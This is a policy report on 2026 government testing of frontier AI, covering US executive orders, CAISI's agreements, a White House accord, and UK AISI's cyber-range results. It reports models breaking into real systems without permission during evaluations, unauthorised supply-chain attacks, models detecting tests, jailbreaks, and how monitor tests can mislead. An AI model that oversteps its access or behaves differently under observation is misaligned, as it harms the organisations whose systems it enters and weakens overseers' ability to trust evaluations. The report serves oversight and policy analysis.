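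Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate the three companies' models before and after their public release and do research with the companies on AI security. The government also wants the tests to show how American AI compares with other countries'. By then, NIST had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, but it did not explain in its announcement which terms had changed. Meta was the only large American developer without an announced agreement.

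The provision for classified testing may matter more than the longer list of companies. British testers at first had to ask models about harmless stand-ins for weapons, but in a classified setting a government weapons expert could in principle ask about the weapons themselves and compare the answers with what the government knows.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. It had averaged about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024, a respectable pace for a small office. The announcement did not separate quick automated checks from long investigations or give the number of evaluations that had led a developer to change something.

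### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump had planned to issue an order on frontier models in May but postponed it. The earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the one he signed on 2 June gave it 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reported. Warner was right about the delay, but the new order requires nothing of developers, so it does not restore the Biden rules Trump had revoked, which made them report their largest training runs and their own test results.

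Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers frontier models. It begins with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The benchmark does not cover biology, chemistry or loss of control. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult the director of NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

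A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on computer security), the president's science adviser and others. The text could mean that he sets the threshold, decides which models have reached it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, thought the agencies set the threshold together and the NSA director decides when to share results with developers. The federation's reading fits the text better, because the sentence about the director refers to "such a determination" and the only determination mentioned before it is the one about the threshold.

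The order then tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

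The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners. Some news reports were wrong about this, including Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which placed them before the model's "wider release". Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, government testers could start on 30 January, about three months before the public release. On Gizmodo's reading, they would start on 1 April, a month after the banks and power companies got the model.

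Partners get access before the public because a model that is good at finding security flaws helps whoever uses it first. If banks and power companies have it for two months, they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals can use the same model to look for them. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

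Thirty days roughly matches the longest testing periods UK AISI had reported in 2024. But it is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the framework. The order also sets no period for a developer that skips the partners and releases a model straight to the public.

Finally, nothing in Section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed developers that the government can act without a licensing system. That gives some developers a reason to cooperate early and avoid a surprise, but it may make others hesitate to show the NSA how well their models can hack.

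The Congressional Research Service also found that the scheme could miss dangerous models if officials define "covered" narrowly or the review is too short. It also said that companies that take part may face probing questions about their training data and model design, and that the government's collection of these details could attract hackers. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

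Three days after the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore likely to use the models it assesses, which gives it a good reason to test them carefully. But because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it may also find strong hacking ability attractive.

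### The order to stop public reports

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. The officials were worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The week before the report, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI.

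Members of both parties objected. Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should help protect the country from dangerous models, but argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had shown businesses which Chinese models to avoid. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and CAISI to publish as much as possible.

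In his letter of 13 August, Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the Action Plan had asked for them, and that it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He asked Lutnick to justify both steps by 1 September and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

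After the June order, the centre still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from China's Z.ai, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. In the autumn it also published advice on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing. The halt seems to have applied mainly to reviews of American models, which were already rare. As far as NIST's list of the centre's posts shows, its last full reports on American models were those it wrote with UK AISI in 2024, although it had completed dozens of evaluations since then.

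There is a fair case for some secrecy. Attackers could learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model which model to wait for and how to get round its safeguards, and developers may be more open with testers who do not publish. But the 2024 reports were already a workable compromise, since they included the hacking scores and left out UK AISI's biology results. Security does not explain the missing propaganda results, because attackers gain nothing from learning that a Chinese chatbot repeats the Communist Party's account of history.

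CAISI still publishes the faults it finds in Chinese models but shares its findings on American ones only with officials and the companies concerned, which is also awkward for its reputation. Critics had already accused it of serving American industry in 2025, when its DeepSeek report came out, and they could now point to the unpublished findings on American models.

### The undisclosed framework

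The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the framework was complete. A White House official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. The timing was good, because AI agents from American developers had broken into real companies' systems only weeks earlier.

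In October the Federation of American Scientists complained that the framework had no public definition of a covered model and no public criteria for trusted partners. A bank that wanted early access could not find out whether it qualified. The federation was more worried that one person, the director of the NSA, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

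It proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These non-profit laboratories work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers' money because their outside work is restricted. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

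This would make errors more likely to be found, though it would take time and money. The assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which pays many of them and also contains the NSA. They would be well placed to tell the NSA if its test measured the wrong thing, but would find it harder to object if the department wanted a particular answer. Publishing the criteria for partners is the easier reform, because it would reveal nothing about how a model hacks.

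### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia mainly makes the chips on which developers train their models. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the main commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

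1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. This covers risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
2. **An internal checking team.** Its staff check that the controls and monitoring work as planned and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
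3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of independent board members.** It oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company repairs what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. Another clause states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

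The promise about unintended break-ins was a response to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and, later, Meta had disclosed. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Such incidents also made the clause on controls during training useful, because a model can do damage before pre-deployment testing, which usually starts when the model is nearly finished.

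The design resembles the way banks check their own risk-taking, with internal controls, separate reviewers, outside auditors and a board committee. But a bank's auditors work to published standards, and a bank that ignores them can lose its licence. The signatories had yet to write the standards for AI, and the accord has no penalties. It also gives no role to CAISSI or any other government body, whereas the European Union's code of practice makes its signatories report to a regulator.

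*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

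On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had staff who noticed problems but lacked a safeguard for when executives ignored them. A board committee that hears directly from the safety staff could help, provided its members are willing to overrule the executives. An outside tester with a right to publish would help more, because the warning would not depend on anyone inside the company.

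Trump also signed his "super intelligence" renaming order that day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of a new era. CAISI became CAISSI within a month, but the new name did not change its powers.

### Chemistry tests with Scale AI

CAISSI relies on outside help for some of its testing. In October, its partnership with Scale AI released its first product, DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it works. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025, when the centre was still US AISI. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

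Older tests of this kind mostly measure how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist and a poisoner might both ask them. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The test measures whether a model answers correctly and whether it can judge how risky the question is.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best ones about 67%. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

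An accuracy of 67% is worrying mainly because the next generation of models may be more accurate. If a beginner needed five correct answers in a row to make something dangerous, and the model's errors were independent, the best model would get all five right about one time in seven (0.67<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.135), and the beginner might not be able to tell which attempt to trust. A model with 90% accuracy would get all five right about 59% of the time. Real attempts are more complicated, because a person can ask again or check an answer elsewhere, and because chemistry also needs ingredients, equipment and skill.

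DualChem, which Scale presents as a way to study uplift, cannot measure it directly because a set of questions doesn't test a person using the model. A correct answer provides little uplift if the same information is in a textbook, while a partly wrong answer may help a beginner a lot by pointing them in the right direction. On 24 November, CAISSI published a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February 2027.

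Working with a private firm helps a centre with little money, because Scale already has the staff and software to build large tests. But Scale keeps the test data private, so outsiders have to trust its account of the results, and it has a commercial interest in governments wanting more tests. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about, and that the government should still be the one to interpret the results and make policy.

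CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, which had earlier worked with the British taskforce, and an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the agreement with the General Services Administration, CAISI helps evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. Purchasing gives the centre some influence that its voluntary agreements lack, because a supplier that refuses a test can lose a sale.

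### The centre's budget, leadership and independence

By November CAISSI had lost staff and had little money for its many duties. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It had the same amount in 2024, before the Action Plan, the agreements with three more developers and the regular evaluations of Chinese models.

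It had no permanent head either. Fall resigned in July after about three months, according to the Associated Press. Khanna's letter also describes him as having resigned, but elsewhere, citing press reports, it describes him as ousted. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as the centre's acting director. Frequent changes of director are a particular problem for a body that depends on consent, because developers have to trust the people they show unreleased products to.

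Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The two spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but issued a statement that referred to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. The Force coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

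Critics of the arrangement fear that politics will shape the centre's work. A White House that wants good relations with AI companies might soften or withhold a finding that embarrasses one of them, even about hacking or biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

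Others think that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience offers some support for this. Its 2023 taskforce reported to the prime minister, whose backing helped it hire quickly and get developers to listen. Without closeness to Trump, a small office inside a standards agency might become redundant, because the NSA, the Treasury and the Force also claim a role in frontier AI.

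So far the evidence favours the critics. The centre's budget had not grown by November, and the June halt to publication showed that a White House official could decide what the centre told the public. There is no evidence that anybody has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change, because the centre no longer publishes reports on American models that they could compare with other tests. Its closeness to the White House would be less troubling if the centre could publish at least a summary of each evaluation without political approval.

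### Bills in Congress

Under the voluntary system, developers decide whether to let the government test a model and what to do if the tests find a danger. Congress could change either by law. The proposals made by late 2026 differ mainly in which of these decisions they would take away from developers.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would close the largest gap in Executive Order 14409, which lets companies decline evaluation. However, the bill's title suggests that it focuses on civil rights rather than weapons or hacking. An evaluation of whether a model treats job applicants fairly would not show whether it can hack into a power company.

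The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to CAISSI's work. It would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and testing the security of frontier models. In July it was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

Anthropic has also written a bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October, and The Next Web described its main provisions and the reaction. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model, but only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No part of the 2026 arrangements openly gives the government that power. The bill would also override some state laws on AI. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite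 it.

Letting anyone act as an evaluator would help new testing firms start, which is useful while there are few of them. But developers could then choose a lenient one. A licence would let the government exclude evaluators who lack the skills or depend too heavily on one customer, much as accreditation does for laboratories in other industries.

The court test is the more important provision. It protects companies from an official who wants to punish a developer for political reasons, a realistic worry after the events of 2026. But government testers rarely find proof of imminent catastrophe. They more often find that a model completes a simulated attack in six attempts out of ten, or that its safeguards fail against a skilled attacker, and a judge could reasonably decide that neither result makes catastrophe imminent. The European Commission can act on much less, and the developer can challenge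 its decision in court afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the American government to win in court before acting, while the model might already be in use.

Either standard depends on evidence, and the government can gather good evidence only if it can examine the model. Without a right of access, a power to block releases would therefore be of limited use, though access alone would not stop a dangerous release. In July, the Congressional Research Service presented Congress with the choice between continuing to rely on voluntary cooperation and requiring certain models to be tested before release.

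## 2026: what British tests found and what developers did about it

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI model had become the first to take over the institute's small practice network without human help. By December two newer models had broken into a far better protected network that had taken the institute five months to design, build and secure. Developers strengthened their models' safeguards during the year, but there is little evidence that they did so because of a British test.

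### The first complete attacks

A capture-the-flag puzzle tests one hacking skill at a time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. But a real attacker has to combine dozens of skills across many machines, so the institute also built cyber ranges. The first, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

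Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

gentic.news, a technology news site, reported two complete attacks in ten attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the expert puzzles, by 71.4% to 68.6%. That second figure is more than four points below the score UK AISI had first published for Mythos Preview, so a lead of three points means very little.

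Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents a site where computers control industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack the industrial ones. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The success rate on The Last Ones had doubled in a month under the same model name, which is a good reason to state exactly which version a test covered. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had also supplied the newer version to its partners.

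The April result was limited, like the later test of Kimi K3, by a small range with no active defenders. Someone also had to give the model access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute expected such ranges to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and planned new ones with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

### Zero Energy

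The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path deliberately planted for models to find, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

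*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company network with separate corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and permissions. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic and has a separate workstation for administrators' most sensitive work. A model started on one machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. The testers told it only to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

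The table sets the results beside those from the earlier ranges.

| Range | Model | Result published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
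| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

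GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Few security professionals would work a full day for $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

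The models also formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes it less likely that the models succeeded by repeating attacks they had seen in training.

A wrongly configured router made the test easier than the institute intended. It let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network, so the model could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models could get into such a company from the internet, although real companies also misconfigure routers. They are better evidence of what the models can do once inside, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same faulty router to exploit and still failed.

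Several other conditions differed from real life:

- The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion.
- The testers turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
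- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

Most of these helped the models. The last one may have made their task harder, since attackers often get in through a careless employee or a forgotten machine.

The private evaluator Irregular had been more cautious about GPT-6 Astra in September. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. That small gap did not predict the models' very different results on Zero Energy, which is a strong argument for harder tests.

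Irregular found almost no progress in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Being poor at hiding would hamper a model more in a company whose security team is watching than it did in Zero Energy.

### Have real attacks increased?

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by early November experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, expected that to change and warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month.

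The delay has several possible explanations. The public gets the strongest models with their safeguards on, criminals need time to change their methods, and defenders are using AI too. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Cyber range tests can't show which of these matters most, because they measure what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and connected it to a target. Even after taking over an administrator's account, an attacker still has to steal something or shut something down to cause harm.

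The Zero Energy result had its clearest effect on official advice. The NCSC responded the day UK AISI published it, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Most organisations will find it hard to update that quickly, but ministers wanted this kind of early warning from an institute with access to unreleased models.

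### How soon open-weight models catch up

The public warning is useful only if defenders have time to act on it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The institute compared them on separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The Decoder noted that the open models were also much cheaper to run.

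If that lag holds, an open-weight model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough. Open models may take longer to match the original research that Zero Energy required than they took to catch up on easier tasks. The lag also counts only the time between public releases, so it leaves out any months in which a developer uses a model privately.

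### Biology, chemistry and loss of control

UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, brought together two years of results. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. Models also completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023.

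The institute tested models on chemistry and biology with questions about general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques. Like DualChem's, these questions do not test what a person can do with the model, so the report's findings on beginners are more relevant to real harm. Transformer reported those findings under the headline *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But a beginner who can follow one difficult procedure is several steps from a working weapon.

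The report was more reassuring about models copying themselves to other computers. UK AISI thought models were unlikely to manage this in the real world, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

In October 2026 UK AISI published two studies of ways to prevent the misuse of specialised biological AI tools. The first found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective. However, the protection may not survive further training, which anyone who has downloaded the model can carry out. The second tested whether coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from limited information, such as a published paper. Some scientists restrict such tools to people they have vetted, but this achieves little if an agent can rebuild the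 tool.

### Persuasion

The AI Security Institute's researchers also ran large-scale experiments, published in *Science*, on what makes conversational AI persuasive. Such experiments are useful for comparing methods of persuasion, since researchers can change one feature of the conversation and measure how far people's opinions move. They are a weaker guide to elections, because participants have agreed to a conversation that they might end after one message at home, and a change of opinion may fade before they vote.

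### Safeguards

By the time of the Trends Report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some took experts much longer to find. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on the later of two models released six months apart.

The length of the delay after a fortyfold increase depends on the starting time. Fifteen minutes becomes ten hours, and one hour becomes a full working week. Either delay would discourage a casual user, but not a well-funded group. The figure also covers only one pair of models and one kind of request. Transformer reported that protection varied widely between systems, usually because some companies had put more effort into it. Open-weight models had improved least.

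### What developers changed

UK AISI reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it worked directly with developers to find and reduce critical vulnerabilities before release. OpenAI and Anthropic supported this in 2025 with accounts that named the institute and described specific fixes. The evidence for 2026 is less detailed.

British tests most plausibly made a difference to safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributed the improvement to new training techniques, and described earlier work on universal jailbreaks found by automated attacks. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a determined attacker can keep rewording a refused request.

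In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credited a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". It retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, a check that the published 2024 tests lacked. UK AISI probably contributed, given its earlier work with the company, but OpenAI credited outside testers only in general terms, so it is unclear which findings led to which fixes.

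Judging by the dates, the institute had less influence on OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 2 September the company had confirmed the rating, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

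UK AISI published the Zero Energy result three months later and said the result supported the rating for both models. The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the release, so OpenAI could have known the result when it rated that model. But OpenAI had already given the previous model the same rating.

A second opinion is still valuable because a company may play down a danger to avoid restrictions, or exaggerate its model's power to impress customers. Zero Energy gave outsiders some evidence for the second of OpenAI's two conditions, but did not test the first, which concerns many real systems.

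Anthropic made the most visible decision of the spring when it kept Mythos Preview from general release. UK AISI published its evaluation after Anthropic announced the model, so the published result could not have caused that decision, though the institute may have shared its findings with Anthropic privately beforehand. There is no documented case from 2026 of a developer delaying a release because of a UK AISI result.

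The tests may still have had some influence. Developers test for many of the same dangers themselves, so both sides may find a flaw at about the same time, and much of what happens after a test is confidential. A developer could show whether the institute's tests had influence by using its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, to list each serious finding from the institute, the change it made and the result of a retest. It could leave out the details of the attack.

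### Models that notice a test, and models that leave it

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. It might behave better because it suspects that somebody is checking, or do badly on purpose. In the international network's 2025 exercise, a few agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation.

This makes one of UK AISI's September findings hard to interpret. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services that the target relies on. If the model suspected it was in a simulation, the results may overstate how often it would do this in real use. On the other hand, the institute had an incident of its own in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack without permission.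 The institute published an investigation of the causes on 23 October.

Other organisations besides UK AISI lost control of tests. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face had been running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full hacking ability. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

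These incidents show that testing for dangerous abilities is risky, because a model without safeguards does more damage if it escapes. Better isolation is the obvious answer, but it becomes harder to provide as models get better at hacking.

In October, American agencies led by CISA and the NSA responded with voluntary guidance on securing test environments, which also recommends independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. OpenAI now monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning, and does not use a model internally until it has passed an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents isolation during research as the first of several layers of protection. OpenAI had its own incidents to learn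 from, so its changes are poor evidence of British influence.

On 12 October UK AISI published its view of good technical practice for frontier developers. One of its teams attacks the monitors that developers use to watch their own models. In November the team warned that such tests can mislead. Testers check a monitor by making a model misbehave and counting how often the monitor detects it. If they choose misbehaviour that is easy to spot, a weak monitor looks reliable.

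Short testing periods remain a problem. The institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, which left little time to find a faulty router, fix it and start again.

UK AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models in future. Zero Energy still lacks the live defenders that the institute proposed in April. Adding them would show whether a model that can break into a well-protected network can also avoid being caught.

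## September to December 2026: Britain loses and regains access, and debates a law

In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. It dropped the request within weeks, but MPs were already asking whether voluntary cooperation was enough. In November a Commons committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and UK AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham promised new standards and an international agreement. By early December the institute still had no legal right to examine a model.

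### The White House request

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico reported it on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

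Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model while it worked with the US government to widen access. De Zoete, who runs the institute, acknowledged that his staff did not have it. OpenAI's response is less clear. The company declined to comment, and Stan does not name any model that OpenAI withheld. UK AISI reported findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same month.

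On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government confirmed the next day that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

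The institute probably lacked access for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. The *Financial Times* reported in early September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Kelly counted the case reported on 24 September as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. If the early September and 24 September reports were both about Mythos 5.1, the institute went without it for about a month or longer.

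### Whose consent Britain needs

Anthropic seems to have followed the White House's request, although it was not a legal order. The company had reason to be careful, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. UK AISI therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's as well. Its 2024 partnership with the American institute had promised shared access to models but did not prevent the request.

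In July, MPs on the Commons science committee had warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from AI and other key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee wanted an overall plan for making Britain less dependent on foreign companies and governments.

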